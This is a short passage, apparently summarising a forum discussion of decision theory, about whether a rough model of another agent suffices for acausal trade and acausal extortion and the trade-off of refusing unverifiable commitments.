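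The original poster also doubted that extortion needs such a detailed model. As they remembered it, Yudkowsky had suggested that it could be rational to cooperate with a paperclip maximiser in another universe. They asked why, if a rough model of the other party is enough for acausal trade, it would not be enough for acausal extortion. A distant trading partner has the same temptation to pretend, since it saves 100 by producing nothing if nobody can tell the difference. An agent that refuses every party whose commitments it can't verify is therefore safe from strategic extorters, but it gives up trade with partners it can't model well.
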